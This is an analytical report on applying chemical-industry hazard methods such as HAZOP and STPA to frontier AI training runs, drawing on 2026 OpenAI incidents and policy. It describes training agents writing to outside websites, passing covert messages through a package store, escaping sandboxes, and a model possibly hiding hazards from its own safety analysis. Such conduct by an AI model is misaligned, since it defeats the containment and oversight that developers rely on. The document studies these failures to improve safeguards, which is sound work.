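STPA gives no frequencies either. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because they have no data on how often they occur and think invented estimates would look more reliable than they are. This is reasonable for outsiders, but a company with time to fix only 20 problems still has to choose which 20. LOPA could in principle estimate the frequency of a scenario found by STPA, but the analyst would need to know, for example, how often a manager misunderstands an alert, which is harder to measure than how often a gauge sticks.

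Few studies have compared the methods under controlled conditions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, but not with HAZOP. They divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students used each method to list safety requirements for the software.

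| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all the requirements reported | 44 percent | 33 percent | 23 percent |
| Average share of requirement types covered | 70 percent | 63 percent | 40 percent |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures of output, and the difference in the number of requirements was statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the top row "recall," but they add up to 100 percent. Either no requirement appeared on two lists or, more likely, the count included duplicates. The row therefore shows how much each method contributed to the pile, and not how much of the truth it found. STPA's lead over FMEA also shrinks once one allows for time:

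requirements: 0.443 ÷ 0.326 ≈ 1.36 times as many

time: 116 ÷ 94 ≈ 1.23 times as long

requirements per minute: 1.36 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.10 times as many

The experiment used only nine group reports from students with little experience of safety analysis, and it did not measure which requirements mattered most. It is some evidence that STPA prompts beginners to write more requirements, and more varied ones.

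*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), from the Finnish research institute VTT, compares STPA directly with HAZOP. The study covered self-driving carriers that share a port's roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP, with the same system description and about the same amount of time. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the new dangers came from commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, which STPA's four questions cover in much the same way as HAZOP's guide words "early," "late," "before" and "after."

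The differences between STPA and HAZOP were marginal. STPA gave more support for considering systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, checking that a command has taken effect, and accounting for surrounding conditions. It also required more knowledge of the method, whereas newcomers could follow a HAZOP with a good leader. Heikkilä and colleagues reported participants' experience instead of counts of hazards. The teams had also exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their findings more alike.

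They also looked at four earlier comparisons, three from the process industry and one from rail, and could not conclude that either method was clearly better. The STPA handbook, however, claims that in every comparison STPA has found everything the traditional methods found, and more, with less effort. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this. The student experiment contradicts the claim about effort, at least for beginners.

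### Which hazards each method is likelier to find

No published study seems to have tried both methods on the same training run, so the following division is a judgment based on how each method works.

| Hazard | Likelier method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A task has no solvable path | HAZOP | "No" applies directly to a property of the task |
| A package store also carries messages | HAZOP | "As well as" asks what else could flow |
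| Staff resume a run before they understand an alert | STPA | The analyst examines every command and the beliefs behind it |
| Staff assume that an automatic stop would have worked | STPA | Two controllers share one responsibility |
| Nobody maintains the list of approved destinations | STECA | The analyst asks who owns each rule |
| Monitoring weakens through many small exceptions | FRAM | No single change is a deviation |
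| The grader rewards subtly dishonest work | None reliably | Each needs someone to define the dishonesty |

The choice between STPA and HAZOP is hardest for the package store. An STPA analyst who listed "write to the package store" as an action of the agents would probably find the message board. But a control diagram shows only the paths that the people drawing it already know about, and no one had planned for agents to communicate through the package store. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" is a better prompt for finding something that nobody put in the design.

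STPA and HAZOP are easy to combine because each fills gaps in the other. A control diagram from STPA would have given the HAZOP team the parameter it was missing, the conditions for a restart. A HAZOP row such as "the reasoning log fails for one task type" explains how a manager could come to believe that a run is quiet. Heikkilä and colleagues regard STPA as complementary to HAZOP and leave open whether it could replace HAZOP. If a company already has accurate diagrams of its sandboxes but no written rule about who may restart a run, a short STPA would probably be more useful than another day of HAZOP.

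Combining methods gives less protection if the same people do both studies, because whatever they leave off the worksheet may be missing from the control diagram too.

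## What a study before launch would require

How much a hazard study misses depends partly on what the company gives the team. At a chemical plant, a team can expect current drawings, records of equipment failures, members who operate the process, authority to delay start-up, and a system for following up its recommendations. AI companies have some of these. OpenAI, which has described its training practice in some detail since July 2026, put several of them in place only after its agents attacked another company.

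### Five things a plant can supply

A plant's drawings go out of date slowly because changing the plant means cutting and welding pipe. OpenAI's research systems in the spring of 2026 would have been harder to draw. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a shared cache. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used that cache on May 26 to write files to an outside website, so a connection that a team might have drawn as one-way ran in both directions. By June 17, agents were also exchanging messages through a second copy of the package service, which a team that knew about only one copy would have missed.

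OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company later reviewed its halted workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. That review probably produced much of what a HAZOP team would need.

Failure records should be easier to keep in software than at a plant. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines from September 28, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the guidelines include storing the records of all agents in training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. A LOPA analyst would also need a count of the attempts that safeguards stopped, but OpenAI has mostly published individual incidents.

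The *team* at a plant must include someone who has worked with the process. For a training run, that would mean the engineers who launch runs and the staff who answer alerts at night. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The senior leaders who then review the case include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and probably none of them answers alerts at night.

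Any one of them has the authority to veto the run, which on paper is more power than many HAZOP leaders have. OpenAI also makes a senior leader directly responsible for the safety case and counts this in performance reviews. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

*Follow-up* is the hardest condition for outsiders to judge. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the safety case and call for a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines that case. A HAZOP would add a named person responsible for each repair and a deadline. Someone should also check each repair, because the valve at Grindsted was only partly fixed.

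### The last check, and the changes after it

Even a good study may not match the plant that gets built, so OSHA requires a pre-startup safety review to confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, staff have completed their training, and the employer has dealt with the hazard analysis's recommendations. At Grindsted, inspecting the actual plant revealed about 20 hazards that the drawings could not have shown.

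For a training run, the reviewers could try forbidden connections from inside a sandbox, compare the monitor's records with the agents' actual commands, and have the night staff practice a shutdown. They would do this on the real system, shortly before launch.

*Management of change* covers later changes to the plant. Before changing its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last, and who has to authorize it. The employer must also tell affected workers about the change before they start up the changed process. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind," such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. The explosion at Flixborough shows why small changes matter. The plant had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no suitably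 qualified engineer had designed.

A training run needs its own definition of a replacement in kind. One possible version is:

| What changes | No new review | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Another task of a type the team has studied | A new type of task, or a longer time limit |
| Grader | The same tests on a faster machine | New tests, a new grading model, or a penalty that covers more of the output |
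| Tool | A new version with the same functions and permissions | Any new ability to write, send or connect |
| Credential | A replacement with the same permissions and users | Wider permissions, or more workloads sharing it |
| Checkpoint | Test results within the limits set at the last review | A result outside them |

Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning would have gone in the right-hand column. The number of agents working together probably belongs on the list too. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and cites such large groups of agents as a reason for stricter controls in research than after release.

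The checkpoint row least resembles anything at a plant. The invented run makes 12,500 weight updates in 35 days, and a team can't meet for each one. But it saves only 208 checkpoints, and a program could test every one on, say, 50 practice sandboxes with known weaknesses. Suppose the checkpoint the team studied escapes from 10 of the 50. The company then has to decide how many escapes trigger a new review.

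A model whose ability stayed at 20 percent would, by chance, escape from 15 or more practice sandboxes in about 6 percent of tests, which is about 13 false alarms over 208 checkpoints. Raising the limit to 20 escapes would reduce the chance to about 0.09 percent per test, or about one false alarm in every five runs. But a model could improve from 10 escapes to 19 before anyone had to look at it. The company could reduce this problem by adding more practice sandboxes, which require fewer resources than meetings.

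### What OpenAI now does before and during a run

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models that reached its highest risk level, "Critical." Below that level, its requirements concerned deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By then it had evidence that its next model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

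Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Kahn dates this pause to late July, although the company announced it on August 18. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI trained at smaller scale and collected evidence that its models were behaving as intended. Chemical companies similarly build a pilot plant before the full-size one. But OpenAI named no test result that would allow the large run to start.

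The second pause followed the escape of September 20 and lasted until October 1, according to 日本時事新聞. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. This time OpenAI said that before resuming it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

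OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes red-teaming in which agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training had resumed with internet access blocked. A guideword study might have suggested where to look for some of the weaknesses that red-teaming found, but it could not have shown that they existed.

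Once a run is under way, OpenAI relies on monitoring and intervention. Its technical report doesn't specify levels for the severity thresholds it plans for reinforcement learning, but it lists behavior that should trigger escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents or runs. OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, a question that STPA showed was unresolved in the invented run.

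OpenAI requires the monitoring behind its 30-minute pause rule for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This is a form of management of change, in which a more capable model automatically gets stricter treatment. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate output.

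OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out how safeguards should differ between research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The research stage also has a central "Control Room" that stops models' output within 35 seconds of a command, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if the Control Room fails. Safety engineers call this failing safe, and they often design valves to close when they lose power for the same reason.

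In the invented run, about 58 rollouts would finish in 35 seconds, compared with 6,000 in the hour its design allows for alerting staff and pausing. Stopping the run has therefore become much faster than deciding to stop it. A clearer rule about when to use the stop command could save most of an hour, while speeding up the command itself would save only seconds.

OpenAI's guidelines are close to a pre-startup review because they require an argument about safety before a run starts or continues. Anthropic's risk report, by contrast, assesses models that already exist, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon accompanies a finished model. Either company may review its runs privately before starting them.

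A safety case also differs from a HAZOP in that its author argues that the run is safe enough, while a HAZOP team looks for ways it might not be. The dissent report partly corrects for this, but one person looking for flaws in a colleague's argument will tend to examine only the stated assumptions. Guidewords could help that person find unstated ones.

### Weeks of meetings, or a machine that drafts the worksheet

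Studying the seven nodes of the invented run would take 14 to 28 hours at two to four hours per node, or four to seven half-day sessions. Studying every deviation at the pace of Pumfrey's car-brake trial would take half-day sessions for six weeks to ten months. Only the shorter study seems practical for a company that starts runs often, perhaps with a longer yearly study of the parts that all runs share.

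OpenAI's two pauses offer a rough comparison. They lasted about 25 days in total. If a short study delayed each launch by a full week, it would save time overall if it prevented one such pair of pauses in every three or four launches:

25 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.6

The team could also meet while engineers prepared the run, which would shorten the delay. But nobody knows whether a study would have prevented either pause, and it would take time from people who are hard to spare.

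Language models could do some of the hazard analysis. Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 tested this on conventional engineering. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had a model analyze a portable water production system, using prompts that split the task into steps and included worked examples. Experts then judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the results. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared a model's safety analyses with those of experienced engineers. Both papers treat the model as support for the early stages of an analysis.

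In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), the cheapest model produced a worksheet for about one cent, and the most productive listed 34 scenarios per worksheet. But only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios made sense, and the models relied too heavily on procedures as safeguards. At those rates, if a model filled in all 1,386 possible entries for the invented run, the team would have to reject about 870 to 1,120 of them. The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a trial in which a week of refining the prompts greatly improved the output, though some implausible failures always remained.

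These results come from older models, and current ones may well do much better. But even a very good model would raise problems if it analyzed its own training. It might share the agents' blind spots. Its worksheet would also show which safeguards are weakest, so the company would have to keep the worksheet away from the agents and out of later training data. And if the model deliberately left out a hazard, the omission would look just like an oversight.

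One partial answer is for engineers to plant 20 faults, such as an unnecessary write permission or a missing log, in a copy of the design and count how many the model reports. Finding 18 would be encouraging, although real faults may be subtler. The company could also give the design to another developer's model. In either case, the human team should write its own list first, because people who start from a long, fluent draft may stop looking for faults it missed.

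### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Separately, they must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The act does not require a hazard study before a training run starts.

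The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes a little closer. Companies that sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development. They choose the points that trigger lighter evaluations, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. The full report is due when the model goes on the market.

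OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under both sets of rules, states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle," whereas a plant manager must assess hazards before start-up. The framework does have a counterpart to management of change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also review the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, so a five-week run could begin and end between two reviews.

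Two proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, outlines legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. That last power would let somebody outside the company delay the start of a training run. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would leave ample time for a HAZOP.

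OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of agreed capability levels. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

### Whether to make it compulsory

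Critics of a mandatory study could argue that requiring a worksheet gives companies a reason to produce one that merely looks complete. The British fuel depots show how easily companies can fill a required analysis with borrowed numbers. A regulator could respond by checking a few rows against the real system instead of reading the whole document. The inspectors would need to understand training runs, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies.

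False assurance is a more serious worry because it has already happened. The safety case for the September 20 run had a central assumption about internet access that was wrong. A HAZOP worksheet could be wrong in the same way. Still, a written assumption gives testers a specific claim to test, and OpenAI could identify the failed one within days. A company without a written record might have argued for weeks about what it had expected.

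Delay is another concern. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Nick Moës, executive director of The Future Society, who said that a company slowing down alone risks being "replaced by Anthropic" and that a pause has to cover the whole industry. This is a good argument for a common rule rather than voluntary action. Critics of a common rule suspect large companies of designing requirements that only they can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture."

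OSHA required hazard analysis without proof that it reduces accidents, which was reasonable after the deaths of the 1980s. But by then the chemical industry had used HAZOP for over 20 years, so OSHA knew that companies could do it and that it found real faults. Nobody has comparable experience using HAZOP on training runs, so for now the case for trying it is much stronger than the case for requiring it by law. A law could more safely require some documented search for hazards before a run and leave the choice of method open, as OSHA's rule partly does.

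### A trial on six runs

A company could test whether the method works with a fairly small study. It could choose six ordinary runs and form two teams for each. One team would use guidewords and the four STPA questions. The other, with equal experience and the same number of hours, would review the run in the company's usual way. Without the second team, the company couldn't tell whether the first team found faults because of the method or because experienced people had time to look for them.

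Before launch, each team would list up to 30 events and give each a probability. The events would have to be specific, such as "an agent writes to the package store during the first week" rather than "agents misbehave." An outside organization would hold both lists so that nobody could edit them later. After the run, reviewers who had not seen the lists would search the records and write down every event above an agreed severity.

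The company could then calculate three scores: the share of the serious events that each team had listed, the share of each team's predictions that came true, and the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the package-store event happened, a team that had given it a probability of 0.8 would score 0.04, and a team that had given it 0.1 would score 0.81. Answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, so a team's probabilities are useful only if they score lower than that.

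The company would want to fix the faults that good predictions reveal, and should fix any dangerous ones, but the predicted events would then not happen. To score those predictions fairly, engineers could reproduce the original fault in an isolated copy of the system and see whether agents exploit it. The teams would also estimate the probability of each event after the repair, and the real run would test these second estimates.

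Six runs are too few to show an effect on serious accidents. If each run had a 5 percent chance of one without any hazard study, the chance of seeing none in all six would still be 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. Smaller events are common enough to be informative. Suppose exactly one of the two teams predicted each of 20 such events. If the guideword team predicted 15 of them, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. If it predicted 14, the figure would be 12 percent, and the company should probably repeat the trial before changing its practice.
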